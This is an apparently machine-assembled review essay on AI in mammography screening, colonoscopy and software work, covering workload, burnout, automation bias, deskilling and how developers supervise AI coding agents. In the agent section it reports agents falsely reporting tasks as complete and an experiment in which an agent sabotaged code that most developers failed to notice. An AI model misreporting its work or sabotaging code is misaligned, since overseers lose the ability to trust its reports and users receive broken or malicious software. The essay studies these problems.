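The MASAI papers call the number of readings "workload", but the term used for pilots and plant operators would be "task load". The trial's outcomes do not include a rating of mental effort, and Lång and colleagues say they did not measure the time saved. They estimate that one radiologist would have needed 4.6 fewer months to read the AI group's scans than the control group's, assuming 50 readings an hour in both groups.

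That assumption may not hold, because the procedure changes which scans radiologists read. High-risk scans made up about 7 per cent of individual readings under double reading and about 13 per cent with AI, since they still get two readers while most others get one. Suppose, with invented times, that a high-risk scan takes 120 seconds and any other scan takes 40. For 1,000 scans, of which 70 are high-risk, and leaving out consensus meetings, the totals are:

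| Procedure | Readings | Time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading | 2,000 | 25.3 hours | – |
| AI decides who gets a second reader | 1,070 | 15.0 hours | 41% |
| The same, plus 10 seconds a reading to check the AI's output | 1,070 | 18.0 hours | 29% |

The number of readings falls by 46.5 per cent in both AI rows. The time saved could also be greater, at 51 per cent, if a low score led radiologists to read the other scans in 30 seconds each with no extra checking.

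Few studies have measured how long radiologists take to read a mammogram with and without AI. *ESR Essentials*, recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites an experiment in which a reading took 146 seconds without AI and 149 with it. *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of chest X-rays in which AI could shorten readings when there was no abnormality and lengthen them when there was one. *Radiologist burnout* (Parikh and Lexa, 2026) describes a review of 48 studies of AI in medical imaging. About two-thirds of the studies that measured time found a saving, but the reviewers found no significant effect when they pooled comparable studies.

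Reading screening mammograms is also a small part of a breast radiologist's job. In *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading mammograms?*, Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026) used records of more than 438,000 readings in Norway's programme. The median reading took 25 seconds and the mean was 41. Even at a minute each, readings would take up only 9 per cent of radiologists' working time, so replacing one of the two readers with AI would free 4.5 per cent.

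Extra recalls could cancel that gain, because each takes about an hour of a radiologist's time. Hovda and colleagues calculate that if the recall rate rose from 3.2 to 5.5 per cent, the additional work would exceed the reading time saved. In MASAI, the 48,444 fewer readings would save about 807 hours at one minute per reading, while the 83 extra recalls would add only about 83 hours.

Reading time does not measure how demanding the work is. In the 2023 analysis, radiologists found a cancer in one of every 14 scans on the double-reading list, compared with about one in 1,000 on the single-reading list and one in 200 under standard double reading. A radiologist on the single-reading list makes fewer difficult decisions but must stay alert for cancers that are even rarer than before, which people in vigilance experiments rate as hard work. A radiologist on the double-reading list sees one suspicious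 scan after another. Parikh and Lexa warn that reading only complex cases all day may be stressful, and point out that normal scans help radiologists keep a sense of what normal anatomy looks like.

Radiologists also had to decide when to overrule the AI. They recalled only 38.9 per cent of the women whose scans it had flagged as riskiest. Dismissing the other warnings kept false positives down, but each time a radiologist had to examine the scan and take responsibility for overriding a strong warning.

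### AI use and burnout

Burnout is exhaustion, cynicism and reduced effectiveness caused by long-term stress at work. Liu and colleagues surveyed 6,726 radiologists in Chinese hospitals between May and October 2023, and 89 per cent of those they invited replied. The survey covered radiology in general, not just breast screening. The team classed 3,017 radiologists as AI users because they said they had used AI to interpret images regularly or consistently in the past year.

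Among AI users, 42.9 per cent met the study's definition of burnout, compared with 37.3 per cent of non-users. But AI users also worked longer hours and read more images a day. After Liu and colleagues weighted the answers to make the groups more alike, the figures were 40.9 and 38.6 per cent, so differences between the groups accounted for more than half of the original gap. The remaining difference was small but statistically significant, and came from emotional exhaustion. The odds of burnout were higher among people who used AI consistently than among those who used it regularly.

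The link between AI use and burnout seemed to depend on radiologists' attitudes to AI. Among radiologists with low acceptance of AI, regular users had 55 per cent higher odds of burnout than non-users, while among those with high acceptance the odds were 10 per cent higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues also describe the link as stronger among radiologists with heavy workloads, but that difference was not statistically significant.

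The survey was conducted only once and relied on respondents' own reports of how often they used AI, so it cannot establish that AI caused the exhaustion. Exhausted radiologists may turn to AI for help, or overstretched hospitals may be quicker to buy it. Even after weighting, AI users read slightly more images a day (a median of 120, against 112), though the analysis also adjusted for a workload score.

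By contrast, a second Chinese survey, by Fang and colleagues, found that radiologists who had used AI for longer reported less burnout, according to Parikh and Lexa. Both results could hold if AI is stressful at first but becomes less so with practice, or if people who find it stressful give it up, leaving only satisfied users in the long-term group. Following the same radiologists from before they start using AI would help to separate these explanations. As of February 2026 nobody had published such a study, according to a commentary by Nedim Beste and Thomas Dratsch that AuntMinnieEurope's *Can AI save radiologists from burnout?* summarises.

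The evidence is stronger for AI scribes, which draft a doctor's notes from the conversation with a patient. Scribes reduced burnout or exhaustion in the randomised trials included in *Artificial intelligence-driven work systems and employee burnout*, a systematic review from October 2026. A likely reason for the contrast is that a scribe takes over a chore, whereas AI that reads images gives the radiologist a second opinion to deal with. Parikh and Lexa report that some radiologists now write down why they disagree with an AI's false alarm, partly because the AI's finding may stay on record permanently with the images.

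### When the AI is wrong

MASAI's researchers showed radiologists the risk score to influence their readings. They expected readers to raise fewer false alarms on scans scored as low-risk and to miss fewer cancers on scans scored as high-risk. This works only if the score is right. In the 2023 mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions misled even very experienced readers. Moderately experienced readers did little better than beginners, and their accuracy fell from 81 to 25 per cent when the suggestion was wrong.

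Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, report that less experienced readers were more likely to accept a suggestion that was too alarming, but that errors of omission were about equally common at every level of experience. If experience offers little protection against false reassurance, single reading of low-scoring scans is particularly risky, because nobody else will look at a scan that the first reader wrongly clears.

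Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experimental studies with 19,774 participants, 11 of them in healthcare. Professional experience protected people most consistently against following wrong advice, but only partly. In one study, 30 doctors read heart traces. When a wrong computer diagnosis was attached, accuracy fell from 85 to 42 per cent among cardiology trainees and from 86 to 27 per cent among the other doctors. Distrust did not protect people in another study, where radiologists rated advice lower when they thought it came from an AI but relied on it anyway.

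Explaining the AI's output with heatmaps, coloured overlays that show which parts of a mammogram influenced it, improved radiologists' accuracy only when the AI was right. When it was wrong, radiologists tended to diagnose cancer where there was none. Making people do more of the thinking worked better. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, participants followed wrong advice less often when the system made them decide for themselves first, wait for the advice or ask for it, but they preferred systems that required less effort. In a study of staff selection, warning people that the AI could make mistakes led them to check it more thoroughly, while stressing their responsibility for the decision did not.

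Not every study found automation bias. In three studies, people mainly followed advice that agreed with what they already believed. The tasks and measures vary too much for the review to give a single figure for how often people follow wrong advice.

When doctors see the AI's advice also affects how they use it. Cabitza and colleagues found that showing doctors the AI's answer first improved their overall accuracy but made them more likely to be swayed by its wrong answers. When doctors judged first, some clung to their own view, and others came to trust the AI too much after it had agreed with them. MASAI combined the two approaches by showing the score before the reading and the marks after it.

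Lång and colleagues saw no sign of harmful automation bias, because false positives did not increase. But single reading tends to reduce false positives anyway, which could hide an increase caused by the AI, and false positives don't measure false reassurance. The later figures on interval cancers are better evidence about that. If low scores had often led radiologists to overlook visible cancers, more cancers should have appeared between screenings, unless the AI's help with other scans offset the missed ones.

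Reliance on the AI may also change with time. Lång and colleagues warn that evidence of safety could make radiologists rely on it too much. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to use the AI, since the advantage in cancer detection grew from 20 per cent in the first analysis to 29 per cent in the full trial. Chance could also explain an increase of that size. It is harder to tell whether the AI changed how well radiologists read without it, because the same radiologists kept switching between the two groups.

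## Colonoscopy: detection skill after working with AI

Colonoscopy offers a better test of what AI does to unaided skill, because researchers have compared how well doctors perform without AI before and after they start using it. The doctor, called an endoscopist, passes a flexible tube with a camera through the patient's large bowel. While slowly withdrawing the tube, the endoscopist searches the live video for polyps, growths on the bowel lining. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, so removing them prevents cancer.

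A single colonoscopy misses about a quarter of adenomas, according to figures cited in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025). Some never come into view, and others appear on the screen but the endoscopist doesn't recognise them. AI detection software helps with those that appear on the screen by analysing the video in real time and drawing a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The endoscopist then decides whether it is one.

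The usual measure of an endoscopist's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. But the rate also depends on the patients, since men and older people have more adenomas.

AI raises the adenoma detection rate while it is switched on. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which the rate was 44.7 per cent with AI and 36.7 per cent without. It is less clear how many cancers this prevents, because many of the extra adenomas are tiny. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, argue that the rate predicts cancer mainly because it reflects how thoroughly a doctor inspects the bowel, which AI does not necessarily improve.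 According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, no randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces bowel cancer.

### A fall in detection at four Polish centres

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. The centres introduced AI in November and December 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, the AI switched on or off automatically depending on the date.

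The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after AI was introduced, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

| Examinations | Number | With an adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
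| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Advanced adenomas are the kind most likely to become cancer. The number found per examination hardly changed, but there were too few to rule out a real difference.

In a commentary quoted in The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, Omer Ahmad of University College London called the study the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. *Augmentation or erosion?* more cautiously classes it as a "signal", its term for a finding that comes from a single study or from a study design that allows other explanations.

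### Other explanations for the fall

The study had no comparison centres without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have lowered the rate. The patients in the second period were slightly younger (median 59, against 62), which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result.

Other differences between the patients are harder to adjust for. The reason for the examination was not recorded in 37 per cent of cases. Poland also suspended its bowel-screening programme on 1 January 2022, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The researchers also had no data on withdrawal times, so they could not check whether the doctors had started working faster.

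Zhou adds that the paper does not make clear whether the date determined AI use for every patient in the second period. In the first period, the four centres contributed 197, 198, 199 and 201 examinations, which looks more like a target of 200 each than a full count of three months' patients, although the paper says it included all eligible ones. If the centres did select records, how they chose them could have affected the rate.

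The fall was also uneven. The published counts imply that the detection rate dropped by 12.1 and 8.4 percentage points at the two centres with the highest starting rates, and by 3.8 and 0.8 points at the other two. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent among the five women endoscopists, and from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent among the 14 men. The five women therefore account for about two-thirds of the fall, so it is less certain that experienced endoscopists in general would respond the same way.

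In a randomised trial, the same device raised detection by about 20 per cent, which would have lifted the doctors' unaided autumn rate from 28.4 per cent to about 34. Their rate with AI in the winter was only 25.3 per cent. They may have been searching less carefully even with the AI's help, or the winter's patients may have had fewer adenomas. The difference between AI on and AI off in the second period was only 2.9 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

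### Are the benefits of AI exaggerated?

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI. If doctors in those trials also used AI on other patients, they may have done worse than usual in the examinations without it, making the AI look better by comparison.

A large US study avoids this problem because its comparison doctors worked at hospitals without the AI. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) covers more than 334,000 colonoscopies at 42 randomly chosen Veterans Health Administration facilities that received AI and 97 that had to wait. The detection rate rose from 50.7 to 54.9 per cent at the facilities with AI and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 per cent at the others. Dependence on AI cannot have lowered the rate at hospitals that did not have it, so the relative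 gain of about five percentage points is probably real.

GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that endoscopists' detection improved whatever their starting detection rate, even among those who already found adenomas in more than 65 per cent of patients. A quarter of the 124 endoscopists who answered a survey worried about relying on the AI too much.

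Dominitz and colleagues did not test how well doctors at the AI facilities worked without it, so they leave the question of deskilling open. Switching the AI off for a random sample of patients at those facilities, while the other facilities were still waiting for it, could have helped to answer the question. The Veterans Health Administration has since decided to buy the devices for all its facilities, so it will no longer have a comparison group of facilities that have never used them.

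### No decline in Japan or Norway

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed endoscopists at one Japanese hospital from 2021 to 2023. Half the examination rooms had AI, and the doctors worked in both kinds of room. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 examined without it on age, sex, reason for the examination and bowel cleanliness. Misawa, Kudo and colleagues (2025) reported detection rates of 40.5 per cent with AI and 32.4 per cent without in an earlier summary, *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection*.

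To look for deskilling, the researchers tracked examinations done without AI over time, using a running score of successes and failures. Detection improved among doctors whose rate had been at least 25 per cent before the AI was introduced, and did not change significantly among the others.

This is reassuring, but every doctor had access to AI, so ordinary improvement over three years could have hidden some loss of skill. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, also notes that the study included no beginners and that some of its authors had helped to develop the AI. The editorial is wrong that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced endoscopists. All 19 were highly experienced, so inexperience cannot explain why the two studies disagree.

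Henry and East noticed that the Japanese doctors had found more large adenomas and cancers without AI than with it, and suggested that the AI draws attention to trivial polyps and away from dangerous ones. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura and colleagues say that the cancers averaged 20.6 millimetres across, too large for AI to make much difference, and that the patients probably differed in ways the matching had missed. They give cancer rates of 1.8 per cent without AI and 0.7 per cent with it, but their count of 31 cancers among 2,356 patients without AI is 1.3 per cent. Any important difference the matching missed would weaken the comparison between AI and no AI more than it would weaken the evidence on unaided performance over time.

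*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial in which 13 endoscopists at three clinics worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 examinations in each phase. Seven were inexperienced, with between 100 and 1,000 previous colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000. The trial measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, whether or not it was an adenoma.

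| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% (216 of 678) | 39.5% (257 of 651) | 36.3% (173 of 476) |
| Experienced | 28.3% (304 of 1,075) | 26.7% (291 of 1,088) | 27.2% (284 of 1,045) |

The AI helped only the inexperienced doctors. Neither group's detection rate differed significantly between the periods before and after using it. The results are compatible with the experienced doctors' rate having fallen to as low as about 23 per cent or risen to as high as about 31 per cent, so the trial could have missed a moderate loss.

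Most of the improvement that the inexperienced doctors seem to have kept is due to who did the last examinations. Three of the seven did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the final phase. The other four, who did 88 per cent of the examinations in that phase, had started with higher detection rates and improved only from 37.5 to 38.8 per cent. The final phase also came about 17 months after the first, on average, so the doctors had gained experience that could offset a loss of skill.

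Pedersen and colleagues point out that their doctors had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, so they suggest that any harm may be temporary. The experienced Norwegians may also have relied on the AI too little to become dependent on it, since it did not improve their detection rate. Some doctors disliked its sound signal. Yuichi Mori of the University of Oslo belonged to all three research teams, so the findings do not come from rival groups.

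### Doctors who trained with AI

Trainees who rely on AI from the start may never acquire the detection skill that experienced endoscopists can lose. Jason Dominitz, first author of the Veterans study, asked in an interview with GI & Hepatology News whether trainees would learn to look for green boxes instead of polyps. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, describes an accompanying editorial which warned that AI might hide a trainee's weakness until the trainee has to work without it.

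The one direct comparison of trainees here suggests the opposite. Orzeszko and colleagues compared three Polish endoscopists who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. Each had done at least 500 supervised colonoscopies during training. The researchers looked at each doctor's first 1,000 examinations without AI after qualifying.

Those who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5 per cent of patients, compared with 30.3 per cent for the others. They also found more sessile lesions (12.5 against 7.1 per cent), which are flatter and harder to see. They took about nine minutes to withdraw the camera, against eight for the others, although withdrawal times were missing for 38 per cent of examinations. Orzeszko and colleagues think the trainees had learned from the AI's frequent alerts to inspect the bowel more thoroughly.

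Only six doctors performed the 6,000 examinations, so the result is less precise than the number of examinations suggests. The doctors were also not randomly assigned to train with or without AI. If one of the three AI-trained doctors was unusually careful, that would affect 1,000 examinations. The study shows that a doctor can train with AI and still work well without it, but it is too small to show that AI training produces better endoscopists.

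### Lost ability or relaxed attention?

Worse performance without AI can have three causes, and each would need a different remedy:

| Cause | On a day with the AI off | After several weeks without AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Lost ability:** the skill has faded through lack of practice | Worse, even when the doctor searches carefully | Improves gradually with practice |
| **Relaxed attention:** the doctor has become used to waiting for the boxes | Worse, but a reminder to search carefully helps | Soon returns to normal |
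| **Skill never acquired:** the doctor learned with AI and depends on it | Worse than doctors who learned without it | Stays worse until the doctor learns the missing skill |

A loss of skill does not explain the Polish study's results well. The doctors had decades of experience and still did nearly half of their diagnostic examinations without AI, so they had plenty of practice. Airline pilots who had flown with automation for years kept most of their hand-flying skill with much less practice, though they were worse at navigation and fault-finding.

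If AI did cause the fall, relaxed attention is the more likely reason. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who over-rely on AI may become less motivated, focused and responsible when working without it. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which people moved their eyes less when watching colonoscopy videos with AI marking the polyps. That experiment shows how people search with AI, but the habit would explain the Polish result only if it continued when the doctors knew they were working without AI.

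van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, offer a more favourable interpretation. Doctors with AI may spend less effort scanning each image and more on bringing hidden parts of the bowel into view. That could be a good use of their time while the AI is on, but they would miss more polyps if they worked the same way with it off.

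Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works for a time with AI and for a time without it. But any lasting loss of skill would carry over into the period without AI, so the kind of trial Wang and Baiocchi propose would work better. For a year, one randomly chosen group of endoscopists would never use AI, another would use it throughout, and a third would use it for six months and then stop. All three groups would regularly examine some randomly chosen patients without AI.

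If the doctors who used AI throughout did worse in those examinations than the doctors who never used it, AI would be the likely cause. The group that stopped using AI would show how quickly performance recovered. Reminding some doctors to search carefully would help show whether they had lost the ability or were just paying less attention. Researchers could also show every doctor the same recorded videos with known polyps, so that changes in the patients could not affect the results.

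Trainees need a separate trial because they have no earlier level of skill to return to. Researchers could randomly assign them to start using AI on their first day of training, after reaching basic competence, or after qualifying, then test them all without AI after the same number of colonoscopies.

These trials would need about 820 examinations in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. They would need more if a few doctors did most of the examinations.

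### Practice without AI

*Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, sets out training advice from the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy. The society's panel agreed that doctors should be competent in ordinary endoscopy before using AI (93 per cent in favour) and should learn not to rely on it exclusively (97 per cent). The panel also advised clinics to monitor measures such as the adenoma detection rate before, during and after introducing AI (92 per cent), and said they may consider withdrawing the AI if it has unwanted effects.

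The advice rests on expert opinion because the panel found no suitable prospective studies. The panel made no recommendation on whether trainees should use AI from the start or only after learning the basics. According to Zhou, the American Gastroenterological Association's 2025 guideline made no recommendation for or against using AI in colonoscopy because the evidence on cancer and deaths was too uncertain.

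Others have proposed regular practice without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend it for qualified doctors, in routine work or in simulation, and want hospitals to record performance with and without AI separately. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, in a letter published with theirs, recommend periodic sessions without AI for trainees. Lei, Marlicz and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding artificial intelligence literacy in endoscopy training*, would rather teach trainees to work with AI than withhold it, and suggest simulations in which the AI and the trainee disagree.

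Separate records are sensible, but a hospital would need a long time to learn much about an individual doctor from them. If an endoscopist finds adenomas in 25 of 100 examinations without AI, the margin of error is about 8.5 percentage points either way, so the hospital could easily miss a fall of six points. It could detect a change sooner by combining the results of all its endoscopists, but it might then miss one doctor's decline.

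Practising without AI also means missing adenomas in some patients. If AI raises the detection rate by about five percentage points, as in the Veterans study, an endoscopist who switches it off for 20 examinations will find adenomas in one fewer patient, on average. Practising on recorded videos would avoid this, but it would exercise only the ability to recognise polyps, not the skill of moving the camera to find them. No study has yet tested how much practice of either kind endoscopists need, or whether it prevents a decline in skill.

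## Software and security work: supervising AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that can use software tools. Given a goal, it searches files, runs commands, edits a program and tests it, often for many steps without further instructions. An endoscopist who works with AI still holds the instrument and watches the whole video, but a programmer who works with an agent may not write, or even read, most of the code. The programmer becomes a supervisor, as pilots and plant operators did before, but of a machine that takes instructions in ordinary language and will attempt almost any task.

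### Assigning, answering and checking

Suppose an online shop charges the wrong tax on some orders. The developer describes the fault to an agent and says which parts of the program it may change. The agent finds a likely cause, stops to ask whether the tax rule also covers discounted orders, and later asks permission to run a command on the shop's database. Meanwhile, the developer starts a second agent on another fault. When the first agent reports that it has finished, the developer reads the changes, tests them, and either accepts them or asks the agent to try again. A security analyst does similar work when an agent investigates a suspicious login and sets out its reasoning, and the analyst decides whether to believe it.

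*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 14 researchers and developers at Microsoft who often run several agents at once. On average, they estimated that they did 45 per cent of their coding this way, 49 per cent with one agent and 6 per cent without AI. They most commonly ran three agents at a time. The interviewees were chosen for their experience, so they are ahead of most of the profession. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites an April 2026 survey in which 59 per cent of developers used agents, compared with 31 per cent in a larger 2025 survey.

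Agents can now complete whole programming jobs. In an experiment by Long and colleagues, 16 developers had 20 minutes to make six changes to an app they had not seen before. With ordinary agent tools, half of them finished all six. But agents still make mistakes that someone has to catch. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, and 41 per cent said that agents often reported a task as complete when parts were missing or broken. Developers most often stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task (65 per cent), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54 per cent) or changed more than they had asked for (51 per cent).

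### Slower in 2025, probably faster now

The best-known measurement of AI's effect on programmers comes from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, most of which took up to two hours, and a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each one.

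The developers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks when they used AI. They had expected it to save them 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 per cent.

Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing requests, waiting, reading the AI's output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions. By the break-even formula, a tool whose suggestions are rejected this often saves time only if setting it up, checking its output and discarding its failures are all quick. The projects were large and old, with over a million lines of code on average, and the developers had knowledge of them that the AI lacked.

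Some of the developers said that working with AI took less effort. They may have judged the time by how hard the work felt, in which case the AI lowered their mental workload but made the job take longer. Becker and colleagues found the evidence for this unclear, but the possibility is a reason for caution about the many studies that ask people how much AI helps them.

The trial tested tools from the first half of 2025, which did much less on their own than agents do now. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones (METR, 2026).

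| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second experiment, original developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second experiment, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR thinks the second experiment probably understates the benefit of AI. Many developers declined to take part because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and the lower pay ($50 an hour, down from $150) probably put off others. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants left some tasks out of the study because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One left out any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. Working time had also become hard to measure, because people worked on something else while an agent was running.

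The other figures from 2026 are larger but less reliable. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. The speed and value estimates differ partly because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped, such as making an attractive but unnecessary chart. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of value. The median respondent recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, when developers in the trial were slower with AI but thought they were faster.

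METR (2026) also estimated time savings from records of seven of its technical staff using an agent in January 2026. The estimates ranged from 1.5 to 13 times on the tasks where they used it, which METR treats as a loose upper limit. Together, these results make it likely that agents now save experienced developers time, but none of them is a reliable estimate of how much.

### Less work, but demanding supervision

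In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83 per cent of developers agreed that agents reduced their workload, and 72 per cent agreed that agents reduced the mental effort of their tasks. Yet 63 per cent rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding, and half of all respondents reported both a lighter load and demanding supervision. The hardest activities were understanding code they had not written (59 per cent), tracking changes across files, sessions or agents (58 per cent) and not knowing whether the output was correct and complete (57 per cent).

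Both answers can be true. A developer may have fewer hard hours in a week but find each hour of checking harder. Writing code by hand is demanding too, and respondents were not asked to rate it on the same scale. The respondents were also self-selected. Wu and colleagues received 583 submissions and discarded almost two-thirds, mostly because people had answered too fast to have read the questions properly.

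Reading speed limits how much code a supervisor can check. Long and colleagues cite an estimate that agents write 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. At those rates, a person would need three and a half to ten minutes to read what an agent writes in one minute. Someone supervising three agents could read everything only if each agent spent less than a tenth of its time writing. In the survey, 69 per cent of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up.

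Running several agents at once also brings back the problem of keeping track of them. Before the experiment, 11 of Long and colleagues' 16 participants said they had missed changes in an agent's status, 14 found switching between sessions mentally taxing, and 15 had trouble reconstructing why an agent had made a decision. One of the earlier interviewees, who often ran five or six agents, was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine" and so worked through the waiting time that had once given programmers a break.

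Long and colleagues then tested a remedy, a tool that helps developers divide up the work, records each agent's actions and shows on one screen which agents need attention. Each participant worked on one app with the tool and on another without it.

| Measure | Usual tools | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
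| Agents they would be comfortable supervising | 2.56 | 4.00 |

Participants reported less effort in tracking the agents and less switching between them. They did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents. The experiment left out much of the work that developers find hardest, because nobody had to review the code or merge it into a shared project. In real work, a 63 per cent increase in output would increase the amount to check by the same proportion. This kind of display helps a supervisor see which agent has stopped, but not whether the other two are producing correct work.

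### When saved time fills up again

Workload per task can fall while the working day gets fuller. Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of the University of California, Berkeley, spent eight months studying a US technology company with 200 employees. Ye observed people at work and held more than 40 interviews. "AI Doesn't Reduce Work, It Intensifies It", published in the *Harvard Business Review*, describes their findings.

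Ye said in an interview with Laura Counts of Berkeley's business school that employees took on work that someone else would once have done or that nobody would have attempted. They sent requests to the AI at lunch, before meetings and in the evening, so the day lost some of its natural pauses. They also did more things at once, and some ran several agents in the background while they reviewed code or sat in meetings. Often, managers had not asked for any of this. People described a sense of momentum at the time, but looking back over a longer period, some felt busier and less able to switch off.

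If an agent halves the time a task takes and the developer takes on twice as many tasks, the working day stays the same length but contains twice as many decisions about what to ask for and whether to accept the result. A survey question about whether AI reduces workload could miss this, since people may answer with a single task in mind. Ye and Ranganathan's study is good evidence of how work can intensify, but not of how often it does. They studied only one company, had no comparison group without AI, and were still doing the research when they described it.

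The most quoted figures on strain come from a survey of 1,488 full-time US workers by Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which advises companies on adopting AI, and researchers from the University of California, Riverside. They called the strain "brain fry". Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14 per cent of AI users said they had experienced it, and that people who used many tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk. According to Fortune (2026), workers whose use of AI needed close oversight reported 14 per cent more mental effort, 12 per cent more mental fatigue and 19 per cent more information overload.

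These results agree with what developers told Wu and colleagues about supervision, but they are weaker evidence than their publicity suggests. BCG's definition, quoted by ITPro, includes AI as the cause of the fatigue, so the results depend on workers correctly identifying why they were tired. The fatigue may also come from the jobs themselves, if people with demanding jobs are the ones who use AI in demanding ways. Marketing workers reported it most often, at 26 per cent, compared with 18 per cent in software engineering, so supervising coding agents cannot be its only cause.

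### Approving what nobody has read

Developers need to check an agent's requests for permission to act separately from the code it delivers, because actions such as reading a file of passwords or deleting a database may leave no trace in the finished program. Wu and colleagues asked how often developers approved seven kinds of action without looking closely. The share who often did so ranged from 21 per cent for reading passwords or other sensitive files to 36 per cent for using the internet or a connected service.

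Developers who reviewed their agents' code closely were hardly more careful about approving the agents' actions. Among those who closely reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who gave their agents more freedom tended to review the remaining requests for approval less closely. Of those who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who were not. Heavy users may both hear of more problems and face more requests, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents.

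Some of these approvals are sensible, because most requests are harmless and reading every one would take up the time the agent saves. But a rare dangerous request looks much like the rest. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with over 100 developers in which 94 per cent did not notice that an agent had sabotaged the code. Of those who saw an explicit warning, 56 per cent still accepted the malicious code.

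This resembles the complacency that Parasuraman and Manzey described in pilots. However, usage records from the agent Claude Code, which Wu and colleagues cite, show that experienced users more often let it act without asking but also interrupt it more often. They may have replaced a weak check, approving each step, with a better one, watching for signs that the work is going wrong. Developers who inspected a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code were also less likely to approve four of the most sensitive kinds of action without reading them. Having something specific to inspect seems to help more than a general awareness of risk.

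### Security analysts and the flood of alerts

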